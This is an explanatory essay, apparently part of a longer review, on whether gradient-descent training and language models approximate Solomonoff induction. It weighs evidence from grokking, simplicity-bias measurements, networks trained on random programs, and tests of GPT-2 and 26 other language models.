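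He also questions the link to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. The same family of priors results if we replace the fair coin with many other computable random sources, under which shorter programs don't automatically get more weight. Giving every hypothesis some weight guarantees convergence, and the proof doesn't depend on simplicity. His argument holds in the long run, but the weights determine how much a learner can lose before it converges, because a source with weight w can add up to −log₂ w bits of extra loss. With infinitely many hypotheses, any prior has to favour some over others, and the choice of which to favour affects this loss.

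Ebtekar and colleagues answer that a learner should favour what is accessible to it. They give the universal machine access to all the information the observer already has, such as software libraries and stored data, and measure the length of programs on that machine. A short program can then output the whole text of *Hamlet* by downloading it. Similarly, using any programming language the observer knows adds little to a program's length, so the choice of the underlying machine hardly matters. They prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff induction by at most the amount of information about the data that its code contains and the observer lacks. For example, a program containing next year's sports results would predict them better, but nobody can write that program today.

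This is a good answer to the question of which machine to use, but it means the prior differs from one observer to the next. It doesn't resolve Neth's dilemma, because the theorem is about an incomputable predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that any computable predictor can do worse than some other predictor by an unbounded amount, and they leave the trade-off between accuracy and computing time to other work.

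Sterkenburg's last objection is that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and limits. Laplace's rule qualifies, and so does a predictor that always assigns probability ½. The claim that a language model approximates Solomonoff induction is therefore uninformative unless whoever makes it specifies the machine and the limits before looking at the model. One could, for instance, fix a small programming language, calculate the weight of every short program in it, and compare the resulting predictions with the model's.

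## Whether training by gradient descent is a search over programs

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, starts from one random setting of the weights. For each batch of examples, it measures the network's prediction error, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, and makes those changes. It never lists or compares programs. Even so, many researchers at leading AI labs think it succeeds because it does roughly what Solomonoff induction does, with a tiny fraction of the computation. The idea is less popular among machine learning researchers in general.

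It combines three claims:

- Networks can represent programs.
- Among the programs that fit the data, training prefers simple ones.
- Training explores a space of programs as Solomonoff induction does, by keeping every program that fits and weighing them against each other.

It takes separate evidence to show that a network can represent a program, that training finds it, and that training finds it by searching over programs. A network may be able to represent a program that training never finds, as often happens with parity. Training might also reach simple programs by following a single path, without comparing alternatives.

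Researchers disagree about which programs training tends to produce and how it searches for them. Hardly anyone disputes that networks can represent programs, within limits on time and memory. A neural network of reasonable size can compute any function that a Boolean circuit of reasonable size can.

### A network that learned modular addition

The best-studied case of gradient descent finding a procedure is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. A small transformer trains on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gets all of these right but does no better than guessing on the other pairs. If training continues, even with almost no training error left to reduce, accuracy on the unseen pairs eventually jumps to nearly 100% over a few thousand steps. Alethea Power and colleagues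 described this effect, known as grokking, in 2022.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what such a network had learned. For a few frequencies k, it represents each number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, which places the numbers around a circle. It then combines the values for a and b with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

to get the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. Each possible answer c receives a score, which adds up the following term over all the frequencies:

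cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency. For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, which makes a + b − c exactly 113. The wrong answer 38 scores 0.998 at k = 1 but −0.61 at k = 40. The circles are absent while the network is memorizing and appear at about the time it starts to generalize.

This is strong evidence that gradient descent can find a procedure when the data contain only questions and answers, but weaker evidence that networks have a built-in preference for simplicity. A memorized table and the trigonometric method fit the training pairs equally well, and training settled on the trigonometric method because the experimenters had added weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

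The learned procedure is also simple only for a network. A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. A network multiplies and adds real numbers, so it can get sines and cosines with little computation. The procedure covers only 113 numbers, so the example doesn't show what happens as inputs get longer.

Larger networks also contain mechanisms built from parts. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections inside InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. A unit that responds to dog heads gets its input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The unit for cars combines input from units for wheels, windows and car bodies. Many other units reuse the same edge detectors.

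### Generalization and convergence

Advocates call this view the program synthesis hypothesis. They use "program" to mean a mechanism made of simple pieces, each with only a few inputs, like the gates of a circuit. They argue that the hypothesis would explain two puzzles.

Large networks generalize even though they can memorize their training data. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a vision network on ordinary photographs, then trained the same network on the same photographs with random labels. It fitted both sets of labels almost perfectly. It could therefore have memorized the real labels too, but when trained on them it also did well on new pictures. This makes sense if training prefers simple programs, because a fairly short program about shapes and textures accounts for the real labels, whereas random labels have no description much shorter than the full list.

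The other puzzle is that different networks come to resemble each other. When researchers train two networks with different designs on the same images, a linear formula can often translate the internal activity of one into that of the other. Advocates of the view that training is a program search suggest that only a few good programs exist for a task, so separate searches find the same ones.

The hypothesis fits these observations, but so do other explanations. Networks might converge because gradient descent leads them all to the same kind of solution, whether or not better ones exist. Advocates also concede two gaps.

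Nobody has defined what a program is in terms of weights. A memorized table and a trigonometric method can compute the same function, so the function a network computes isn't enough to identify its program. The weights can also change smoothly from a setting that clearly runs one program to a setting that clearly runs another, with no obvious point at which the program changes.

Nobody has explained why gradient descent, a local search, would work so well for finding programs. Known computable versions of Solomonoff induction take exponential time. If gradient descent achieves something similar in reasonable time, it must exploit some unidentified structure in the problem.

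Critics add that researchers have fully decoded very few networks, and that most networks look messy inside. Advocates reply by citing a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used neuroscientists' methods for studying brains to study a 6502 processor running old video games. They learned little about how the chip worked, even though it was running programs. So a messy interior neither refutes nor supports the hypothesis that training is a search over programs.

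### Why short programs correspond to more settings of the weights

A preference for simplicity could come from unused weights. If a neuron never fires, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing what the network computes. A function that needs only a few weights therefore corresponds to a great many settings of the network's weights.

Bushnaq (2025), in *Proof idea*, develops this into an argument that some networks start out with a preference much like Solomonoff's. Imagine a universal machine that runs whatever program is in a store of 1,000 bits. A program that needs only the first 100 bits leaves 900 bits free, so 2^900 of the 2^1000 possible contents of the store run that program. If every content is equally probable, the program has a prior probability of

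2^900 / 2^1000 = 2^−100.

As with the coin flips behind Solomonoff's prior, shorter programs get more weight without any added penalty for length.

A transformer could work in the same way if some of its layers simulated a universal machine with limited time and memory, and the weights in its other layers stored the program. A prior that gives every setting of the weights equal probability would then favour short programs in roughly the same way. Bayesian learning starts from such a prior, raises the probability of settings that predict the data well, and lowers the probability of the rest. It then averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by their probability.

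The limits on the machine need not be a serious problem. A cap on program length is not a problem if a program below the cap generated the data. A cap on time and memory is acceptable if some program within the cap predicts the data well enough. Bushnaq treats the existence of such a program as an assumption about the world, and thinks it holds for many real problems because people can predict a lot with the computers they have. Switching to another universal machine increases program length by the length of an interpreter, as in the theory without limits, and requires somewhat more time and memory.

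### The error bound and its overhead

In the comments on the post, Bushnaq gives a provisional bound for a transformer that feeds its output back into its input. If we measure everything in bits, it is

D ≤ D\* + f · N + f · (9 + 5d)/2 · K + a constant.

D is the learner's total expected error beyond what the randomness of the data makes unavoidable, and D\* is the same quantity for any program that fits within the machine's limits. K is the length of that program in bits, f is the number of bits per weight, N is the number of weights needed to simulate the universal machine, and d is the number of values the transformer passes from layer to layer for each token.

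The overhead is large. With 16-bit weights and d = 1,000, each bit of program adds about 40,000 bits of error, so a 100-bit program adds about 4 million. If the simulated machine takes a million weights, that adds another 16 million. Full Solomonoff induction would have about 100 bits of error for the same program, plus a constant.

The bound is still somewhat informative. A single setting of a billion 16-bit weights has a prior probability of 2^−16,000,000,000, so any network of that size trivially has a bound of 16 billion bits. The bound of 20 million bits is far lower and doesn't grow with the amount of data. Over a trillion predictions, it comes to 0.00002 bits per prediction.

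Bushnaq hoped to reduce the factor (9 + 5d)/2 to 1. In a later post, *From SLT to AIT* (2025), he reports that this was harder than he had expected, because even unused weights are slightly constrained. Suppose the network stores each bit of the program in one neuron. An unneeded neuron stays off only if its bias (a constant added to its input) is strongly negative and its other weights are too small to overcome the bias.

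A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose storing each bit of a program fixes 10 bits' worth of weights, and switching off each spare neuron fixes one bit's worth. In a store of 1,000 neurons, the 100-bit program leaves 900 spare, so its probability is 2^−(1,000 + 900), or 2^−1,900, instead of 2^−100. Shorter programs still have an advantage, but the learner may need much more data to find them.

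*From SLT to AIT* proves a more general result that doesn't mention programs. For any setting of the weights that predicts well, some fraction of all settings give nearly the same probabilities on every possible input. If that fraction is one in 2^20, Bayesian learning does as well as the original setting, apart from a small tolerance per prediction and a one-off loss of 20 bits. The theorem doesn't require the data to come from one fixed distribution, so it still applies if a model learns to recognise animals from outdoor photographs and later has to recognise them indoors.

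But the same theorem holds for polynomials with adjustable coefficients, and Bushnaq doubts that these behave much like programs. Fully connecting networks to programs would require showing that Bayesian learning does almost as well on a network as on programs. Bushnaq calls this a conjecture that is probably false for networks in general and unproved for transformers.

The mathematician Daniel Murfet also objected that a bound of this kind follows from any prior that gives the right answer some probability, and that program length normally appears in the bound only because someone chose a prior based on it. If the weights are real numbers, the main term in the error grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, and its size depends on the "learning coefficient". This is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights precisely enough to halve the permitted error. Murfet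 saw no reason for this number to be closely related to program length.

Bushnaq replied that nobody has to choose a prior based on program length, because the free storage already creates one. They largely agreed that program length gives only an upper limit on the learning coefficient. A network can always make its predictions by simulating a machine that runs a program, but another method, such as using circles for modular addition, may have a lower coefficient.

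### Measurements on small networks

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the bias toward simple functions in real networks. They studied functions that take seven bits and return one. These functions have 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 of them, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers set a network's weights at random 100 million times, without training, and recorded which function it computed each time. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so they approximated it with a measure K, based on how well a standard compression method shortens the list of 128 answers.

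The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is its complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and the network was about equally likely to produce a function at almost any level of complexity. If the preference for simple functions were slightly weaker, with probability falling as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 would together be 1,024 times as probable as those of complexity 20.

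Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, which makes this type of network behave more chaotically. In the most chaotic version, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions dominated because there are so many of them.

They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the rest. The network with a strong bias toward simple functions did well when the target function was simple, and the chaotic version did much worse. Both failed when the target was very complex. This is better evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success, because they changed the bias and the performance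 changed with it.

They also tested whether Bayesian learning describes gradient descent. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the prior probability by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training data. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of all inputs has about a 0.1% chance (0.9^64) of fitting 64 examples. The result closely predicted how often training from 1,000 random starting points would produce a function at each level of complexity.

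Weakening the preference also made networks generalize worse on two standard image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. These networks were too large for the full Bayesian calculation, so Mingard and colleagues could show only that the pattern was similar.

The measurements support the claim that training prefers simple functions, but they provide little evidence about whether it searches over programs. With only 128 possible inputs, a procedure can't be distinguished from a lookup table. The compression method also detects little besides repetition, so it rates the output of a pseudorandom number generator as complex even if a short program produced it. Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from preferences that the training method adds, beyond the one they measured in random networks.

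### What gradient descent can't reach by small steps

Gradient descent can find a solution only if a path of small improvements leads to it. Suppose the inputs have 100 bits and the label is the parity of some fixed but unknown subset of them. A short program can compute the label, because specifying the subset takes only 100 bits. Each example gives one equation about the subset, so solving the equations usually identifies it from slightly more than 100 examples. Solomonoff induction would also learn the rule from few examples.

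A guess that gets one bit of the subset wrong agrees with the true rule on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a completely wrong guess. A learner that makes small changes therefore can't tell when it is close. Theorists have proved that, under standard conditions, gradient descent can't learn large hidden parities in reasonable time. Training on written intermediate steps, as in the parity experiments of Kraus and colleagues, can avoid the problem because a model can learn each step separately.

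Bushnaq accepts the example. He calls gradient descent a "cheap bargain bin" approximation of Bayesian learning and suggests that it is biased towards simple updates, because more weight settings correspond to them. Some critics go further and argue that training tends to make the simplest change to what the network already does, and that the result may be quite different from the simplest solution overall. The hidden parity case supports the critics, since a simple solution exists and training doesn't find it.

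The close match that Mingard and colleagues found is the best evidence that Bayesian results describe actual training, but it comes from very small problems. In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues found evidence against such a match in larger networks, where approximately Bayesian versions of standard classifiers made worse predictions than versions trained in the ordinary way.

Even if the match were perfect, training would differ from Solomonoff induction because a run ends with one setting of the network's weights, not a weighted average of programs. In the earlier example, one program had 256 times the weight of another. Solomonoff induction averages their predictions by weight, but a learner that draws one program at random in proportion to weight picks the heavier one in 256 runs out of 257 and is confidently wrong in the remaining one. At best, then, training draws a sample from a weighted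 set of solutions. It doesn't average over them as Solomonoff induction does, unless the trained network itself combines several programs.

Gradient methods can search over explicit programs when designed to. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes a system that writes each program as a sequence of learned instructions, which a neural network interprets. To solve a new problem, the system makes the choice between instructions continuous so that it can adjust the sequence in small steps to fit the given examples better. It starts from many points at once to avoid getting stuck, and gradually turns the continuous choices into definite instructions. Ordinary training has no separate program to adjust and usually has only one starting point.

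### Programs with loops and circuits without them

Sceptics object that Solomonoff induction mixes programs for a machine with an unlimited tape, while a network is like a processor without a tape. Bushnaq concedes that real transformers aren't Turing-complete, since they run out of ways to label positions. He considers this unimportant, because the memory they can use grows exponentially with their width, and real computers are finite too.

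That is a fair answer about memory, but the comparison is also flawed because a program can loop and a network that gives its answer in a single pass can't. A loop lets a few lines of code describe a billion steps. A single-pass network resembles a circuit, which needs separate parts for every step, so a function with a very short program can require an enormous circuit. *Proof idea* accepts that for such networks the relevant kind of simplicity is closer to circuit size than to program length.

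Bushnaq's argument about programs applies to a transformer that runs in a loop and reads its own output before it answers. This setup is closer to reinforcement learning on written reasoning than to the first and largest stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict each token of existing text in a single pass. So even if the argument is right, it doesn't directly describe how models learn from existing text.

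### A name that was already taken

The term "program synthesis" has referred to a research field for about 60 years. Its methods search a restricted set of programs, for example by trying them all in order or by using logic solvers. One specialist in the field read the hypothesis as a claim that networks do this, and found it baffling. The hypothesis's defender had chosen "synthesis" to suggest that training builds a program gradually instead of testing a long list of programs, but such testing is the first technique that students of program synthesis learn.

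Once the terminology was clear, the specialist made the opposite complaint, that the claim was too obvious to need defending. The specialist argued that a network with limited capacity that reuses parts could hardly do anything except look for fairly simple solutions made of parts. The specialist expected those solutions to resemble biological systems or programs evolved by mutation, which are modular in many ways but also tangled, fragile and not as simple as possible.

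The defender replied that many researchers still think networks just fit curves and have no meaningful structure inside. That may be true, but the exchange suggests that the modest version of the hypothesis is easy to accept because it leaves out most of what makes Solomonoff induction special. A preference for fairly simple solutions doesn't guarantee that a network will do nearly as well as every computable predictor.

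### Whether Solomonoff's theory explains the success of networks

Sterkenburg discusses the work of Mingard and colleagues, who see a similarity between Solomonoff induction and their networks because both include all hypotheses in principle and give exponentially more weight to simple ones. He accepts that the networks' measured preference for simplicity is interesting and possibly important. But that preference is for simplicity as measured by one popular compression method, and he sees no useful sense in which that method stands in for a universal standard. Any learner that a computer can run makes restrictive assumptions. He thinks researchers should find out which data suit the assumptions of neural networks and which don't, and that Solomonoff's theory doesn't help with that.

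He is right that the word "universal" is irrelevant to the experiments, since everything Mingard and colleagues found would be true even if nobody had proposed Solomonoff induction. His more general complaint, that any learner counts as preferring simplicity under some measure, is weaker here. They used a compression measure that earlier work had already applied to such networks, and their predictions about trained networks could have been wrong.

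Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, raise a different objection to the claim. The standard training objective rewards a model for giving high probability to the actual next token and has no term for program length, so they argue that it can't implement Solomonoff induction by itself. Wan and Mei had argued that minimising the training loss approximates the Solomonoff prior. According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of that argument explicitly assumes that the prior it constructs is already close to Solomonoff's.

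The point about the objective is correct, but it doesn't refute Bushnaq or Mingard and colleagues, who think the preference for simplicity comes from how weights map to functions. Two networks can share an objective and differ in this preference, as the ordinary and chaotic networks did. Zenil and colleagues also allow that a language model may learn program-like procedures, and deny only that training it to predict text amounts to Solomonoff induction.

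### What each side expects from larger models

Advocates of the program synthesis hypothesis expect larger networks to keep improving. They think more weights make longer programs available, while the preference for simplicity keeps the network from learning needlessly complicated ones. They accept that a lack of data or the cost of computing could slow progress, but see no limit in principle.

An experiment by Mingard and colleagues supports part of this. They discarded every solution above a chosen complexity, then gradually raised the limit. Once the limit passed the target's complexity, the error of a learner with no preference for simple solutions grew in proportion to the limit, while the error of the network with a strong preference for them hardly changed. Access to more complicated solutions therefore need not increase error, though the experiment doesn't show that a larger network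 will find better solutions.

Zenil and colleagues expect more computation to improve a model's fit to its training objective without changing the kind of learning it does. For open-ended improvement, they think a system must build explicit models, such as programs or equations, and test them against something other than its own output. They consider systems that combine a language model with such explicit models better candidates than language models alone, and they believe the developers of Fable and Astra have already moved in this direction. Sterkenburg does not predict the effects of scale, but his argument implies that a larger network will still have assumptions that suit some data and not others.

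Both sides expect larger models to have lower error, so that result won't settle the disagreement. A better test would use data generated by short programs of known length, because a program's length roughly limits the total excess error of Solomonoff induction on its output. If the excess error of networks moved steadily towards that limit as they grew, even for programs that have no path of small improvements leading to them, training would look more like a search over programs. If it levelled off far above the limit, or fell only where such a path exists, the local view of gradient descent would be the better description.

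## Whether trained models weigh programs when they predict

A language model can learn from its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. For example, it can often continue an invented code correctly after seeing a few words in it. One explanation is that the model combines the predictions of many processes that could have produced the text. If those processes are programs, and shorter ones count for more, the model is doing roughly what Solomonoff induction does.

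As a small example of what this would look like, Zenil and colleagues define a class of 177,591 programs that print sequences of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat one symbol or a block of up to five symbols forever, and the rest calculate each symbol from the previous one or two. As in the Solomonoff prior, each extra bit of description halves a program's weight.

Of these programs, 2,192 still fit after the symbols 0110. One repeats 011 and predicts a 1. Another repeats 0110 and predicts a 0, but its description is two bits longer, so it has a quarter of the weight. Nearly all the others are long rules, split evenly between the three possible next symbols. The table compares the full weighted prediction with three alternatives. The last two alternatives only count symbols and add ½ to each count.

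| Method of prediction | Next is 0 | Next is 1 | Next is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs weighted by length | 25% | 63% | 12% |
| The same programs, weighted equally | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Counts of each symbol so far | 45% | 45% | 9% |
| Counts of what followed earlier 0s | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The first and last rows are similar, although the last method does not use programs. A single good prediction is therefore poor evidence that a model weighs programs.

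### How training could produce a mixture

Suppose a programmer picks programs from this class at random, in proportion to their weights, and trains a network only on their outputs. Many of the training sequences start with 0110, and about 63% of those continue with a 1. The training loss is lowest if the network assigns a probability of about 63% to a 1 after 0110, which is also the weighted mixture's prediction. The network doesn't have to run or compare any programs, because programs with more weight are picked more often and so already supply more of the training data.

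Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, state the general result. If each training sequence comes from a source ν that is chosen with probability w(ν), the predictor with the lowest expected loss is

ξ(x) = the sum of w(ν) · ν(x) over all sources ν

where ν(x) is the probability that source ν produces x. As the text gets longer, the predictions of ξ shift towards the sources that fit it best. A network that reached the minimum would behave as if it were updating a weight for every source, whatever happened inside it.

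The same argument applies to ordinary training text, which comes from many sources, such as recipes, court rulings and computer code. But here the weights are how often each source appears in the data, which need not match the length of any program. Zenil and colleagues point out that even when the data are program outputs, the preference for short programs comes from whoever generated the data.

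### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks to predict the outputs of random programs run on a universal machine. They generated the programs in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions. They stopped each program after 1,000 steps, because some run forever, and limited it to 200 memory cells and 256 output symbols.

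Most random programs do nothing interesting, so the researchers changed the odds of drawing each instruction, which made interesting programs 137 times as common. They prove that, under mild conditions and without the limits on time and memory, sampling with these odds still gives a Solomonoff prior, though for a different universal machine. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) describes another way to sample, in which machines read random bits until they halt and each finished output is one sample.

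The researchers compared transformers with four kinds of recurrent network, which carry a memory from one symbol to the next: a simple version, an LSTM (a design that learns what to keep in memory), one with an added stack, and one with an added tape. They trained three sizes of each model on 64 million sequences. They mainly measured regret, the extra log loss compared with a predictor that knows the true source.

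The clearest results came from a separate test on variable-order Markov sources, where the probability of each bit depends on a varying number of preceding bits. Context tree weighting is the ideal predictor for these sources. On 6,000 new sequences, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM had almost the same regret as this predictor. In the example Grau-Moya and colleagues show, the transformer's predictions overlap with the ideal ones.

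This is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce the behaviour of a Bayesian mixture, but it doesn't show that the network keeps a list of candidate sources and weighs them. Context tree weighting gets the exact answer without checking each candidate, so the network may have learned a similar shortcut. Markov sources are also far simpler than programs in general.

Nobody can calculate the ideal prediction for the outputs of random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff induction, based on the program that had generated each sequence. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. Sequences from longer programs were harder to predict, as expected from the theory.

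But a network could beat the limit on many sequences without detecting anything more complicated than repetition. A program with 40 instructions, each one of seven equally likely kinds, takes 112 bits to specify, even if all it does is repeat a block of five symbols. The researchers' alphabet has 17 symbols, so a predictor that detects repetition loses about 20 bits on the first copy of the block and little after that.

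Training on random programs also helped with other data. Of the models trained this way, transformers transferred best to 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, though the gain in accuracy was small. LSTMs transferred best to the Markov sources.

Transformers failed on sequences four times as long as those in training. Young and Witbrock suggest that the positional encoding may have caused the failure, because the transformers had not been trained on positions beyond 256. If so, the failure is weak evidence of how the networks predict at the lengths they trained on.

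The number of layers is a more basic limit. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that simulating the programs directly would take a network with as many layers as the programs have steps, here up to 1,000, and wide enough to run many programs side by side. A shallower network has to rely on shortcuts, so it can imitate the mixture only where a program's output is easier to predict than to calculate step by step.

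### What a good average can hide

A network that is very close to the ideal mixture on average can still be far from it on particular programs. Li and Teng consider a predictor whose expected loss is at most η bits higher than that of the mixture, over the whole sequence. They prove that on a source with prior weight w, its total squared error is at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

For a source with a weight of 2^−20, or about one in a million, the exact mixture has η = 0, so its error is at most about 22. If η is 0.01 bits, the limit rises to about 11,500.

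Errors of roughly this size can happen. For example, a predictor could copy the mixture perfectly except after one opening that has a probability of one in a million, where it guesses the next 10,000 bits at random. This adds at most 10,000 bits of loss, but the opening is so rare that the average increase is only about 0.01 bits. On a source that always starts with that opening, the predictor does no better than chance for those 10,000 bits.

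When errors are averaged over all sources by weight, the harm from imperfect training is only proportional to η. A model could therefore achieve the low average regret seen in the experiments and still fail completely on rare programs. Most programs are rare in this sense, because they are long and a universal mixture gives long programs very little weight.

Li and Teng suggest adding training data for important but rare tasks. If no source is more than C times as common in use as in training, the error is at most proportional to log C + Cη.

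Ebtekar and colleagues add that data from random programs can't fully explain why a network does well on new sequences, since data alone never determine a prediction. Some of the success must come from the network's own biases, such as training's apparent bias towards simple functions.

### Language models that never trained on random programs

Language models learn from human text, so a natural test is to give them the outputs of random programs. In 2025 a theoretical computer scientist ran this test in a one-week project, using Grau-Moya and colleagues' program generator. The scientist had co-authored one of the papers that describe language models as approximations of Solomonoff induction, but had not seen convincing evidence for the claim.

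The test used 10,000 binary sequences and several sizes of GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Each model read the bits separated by commas. The test counted only the model's probabilities for 0 and 1, rescaled to add up to 100%. It compared GPT-2 with a transformer trained on random programs and with context tree weighting models. The transformer was trained for only 52,000 steps instead of 500,000, and the context tree weighting models were fitted to a separate set of 10,000 sequences.

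The specially trained transformer had the lowest loss, but the GPT-2 models came close, and all the transformers did much better than the context tree models. If the language models had done badly, it would have been hard to defend the claim that they approximate Solomonoff induction.

However, the result is weak evidence for the claim. Most of the sequences were short, and many short programs print simple repetitions. The context tree models learned general statistics from other sequences, so a model that only looked for repetition within the current sequence would probably have beaten them too. Larger versions of GPT-2 were not consistently better than smaller ones, though they may have been slightly better on long sequences. The experimenter concluded that language models might approximate Solomonoff induction or "do something else" that works reasonably well.

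### A proof that applies to any predictor

Wan and Mei offer a proof, rather than a test, of their claim about training and of a second claim, that predicting the next token approximates Solomonoff induction.

For any text x, they build programs with three parts: a compressed copy of x, the number of tokens to decompress, and a random seed that determines how the model continues the text. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can use a model's probabilities to compress a text with probability 2^−500 to about 500 bits. The universal machine contains the language model, so it can decompress x and then write the continuation.

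Adding up the weights of these programs for all seeds gives a quantity M̄(x). It can't exceed the Solomonoff prior M(x), because M(x) includes the weights of all programs, including these. Training approximates the prior in the sense that a better model compresses x into fewer bits, which raises M̄(x) toward M(x).

For prediction, Wan and Mei divide the M̄ of the text with one more token by the M̄ of the text without it. After t tokens, the result is roughly

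t² / (4(t + 1)²) × the model's own probability for that token.

The first factor is the same for every token, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. M̄ therefore makes the same predictions as the language model, but only because M̄ was built from the model's probabilities.

The construction doesn't require a transformer or even a good model. For example, a predictor that always gives the next bit a probability of ½ compresses a million zeros into about a million bits, so M̄ is at most about 2^−1,000,000. If a 50-bit loop prints the same zeros, M is at least 2^−50. M̄ is still below M, as the theorem requires, and makes the same predictions as the predictor, but it underestimates M by a factor of at least about 2^999,950.

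The argument lacks a proof that M̄ is close to M. Zenil and colleagues point out that raising a lower bound doesn't show that it approaches the true value, because the programs left out may still have most of the weight.

The construction also treats the model as part of the universal machine, so the model's weights don't count toward the length of any program. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, this leaves out 16 billion bits. The definition of a universal machine allows this, so the proof is open to Sterkenburg's objection that any computable predictor counts as an approximation if the machine is chosen to suit it.

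Wan and Mei also use their theory to recommend prompting a model with examples whose correct answers it assigns a low probability. In tests on spam detection, emotion recognition and news classification, these examples worked better than ones the model was confident about, especially for smaller models. This is only weak evidence for the theory, because machine learning researchers have long chosen training examples that a model is unsure about, for reasons unrelated to Solomonoff induction.

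### Mixtures of simpler machines

Young and Witbrock present the idea as hypotheses rather than a theorem. Their main hypothesis is that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing prediction method. They treat training and prediction separately, since either could resemble Solomonoff induction without the other doing so.

Proponents of this view cite proofs that neural networks can simulate Turing machines. They also cite the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains smaller networks that would learn a task well if trained alone. Training might strengthen the useful ones, much as Solomonoff induction shifts weight to the programs that fit the data. But this analogy concerns training, so it provides little evidence about what a finished network does with a prompt.

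They also suggest that averaging the weights of many networks, each running one program, could produce a single network that represents a mixture of the programs. This doesn't work in general. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1 or both are −1. With the average weights, 0 and 0, it always returns 0. Another problem, which Young and Witbrock point out, is that the averaged network would have to store the working memory of all the programs in the same neurons.

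Young and Witbrock also list evidence against the main hypothesis. In experiments by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, transformers generalized well on tasks that a finite-state machine can do, but less well on tasks that need more memory. Young and Witbrock therefore suggest that a mixture of simpler machines, such as finite-state machines, may describe transformers better.

This is more plausible than the original hypothesis, but finite-state machines may not be the right class either. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, transformers failed to generalize on four languages that finite-state machines can recognise, but succeeded on the majority task, which no finite-state machine can do for strings of every length. A mixture of counting programs might describe transformers better.

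Training also affects which programs count as short. Young objects that earlier comparisons, including Young and Witbrock's, ignore what a model learns from its dataset. In Young's hierarchical version of Solomonoff induction, a frozen language model would correspond to a prior for machines that training has favoured. For example, the digits 2, 7, 1, 8, 2, 8 begin the number e, which appears many times in a language model's training data. A program for them could be very short in the model's own "language" but much longer in a neutral one. So a language model could weigh programs and still make different predictions from a prior that researchers calculated in a language of their choice.

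### Tests on 26 language models

Zenil and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Wan and Mei. They argue that language models capture statistical regularities without searching for the programs that generate them, and so call the models "Shannon lossy compressors".

One of their experiments used 48 sequences generated by simple rules. Each method saw 16 bits of a sequence and predicted the next 64. A small transformer got 54% right, hardly better than chance. Predicting with all the candidate rules that fitted the 16 bits got 65% right when the rules were weighted by program length and 75% when they were weighted equally. The transformer had trained only on those 16 bits, so its failure is weak evidence about language models. The success of equal weighting suggests that both weighting methods beat the transformer because they had a list of suitable candidates, not because of a preference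 for short programs.

Their larger study does use language models, testing 26 versions from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on the class of 177,591 programs. The models read sequences of digits, and the researchers kept only the probabilities for 0, 1 and 2.

The first test compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, the simple counting method in the third row of the table above. A mixture that gives this method 10% of its weight can never fall more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 symbols, every language model was further behind than that on its worst sequence. The best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. By comparison, 24 random symbols from an alphabet of three carry 38 bits.

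The 3.32-bit figure depends on the weight the researchers chose for the counting method. Without that method, a mixture of the 177,591 programs would give almost every random sequence a probability of zero and fall infinitely far behind. Full Solomonoff induction includes the counting method but weights it by the length of its program. If that program takes 40 bits, Solomonoff induction could fall about 40 bits behind. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model's limit could be larger than 3.32 bits.

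A better question is whether the gap stops growing. The researchers followed some of the models for 256 symbols. For the three that had come closest to the limit, the gap settled at 7 to 13 bits, as it would for a mixture that gave the counting method less weight. For three others, it kept growing, which is harder to reconcile with a universal mixture, though 256 symbols are too few to prove that the gap grows without bound.

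The second test checked whether a model's predictions could come from any weighted mixture of the 177,591 programs. In 80 of 91 cases they could not, and in the rest the measurements were too noisy to tell. But a model fails this test if it gives any probability to a continuation that none of these programs would produce. Solomonoff induction would also fail, because it includes every program outside this set.

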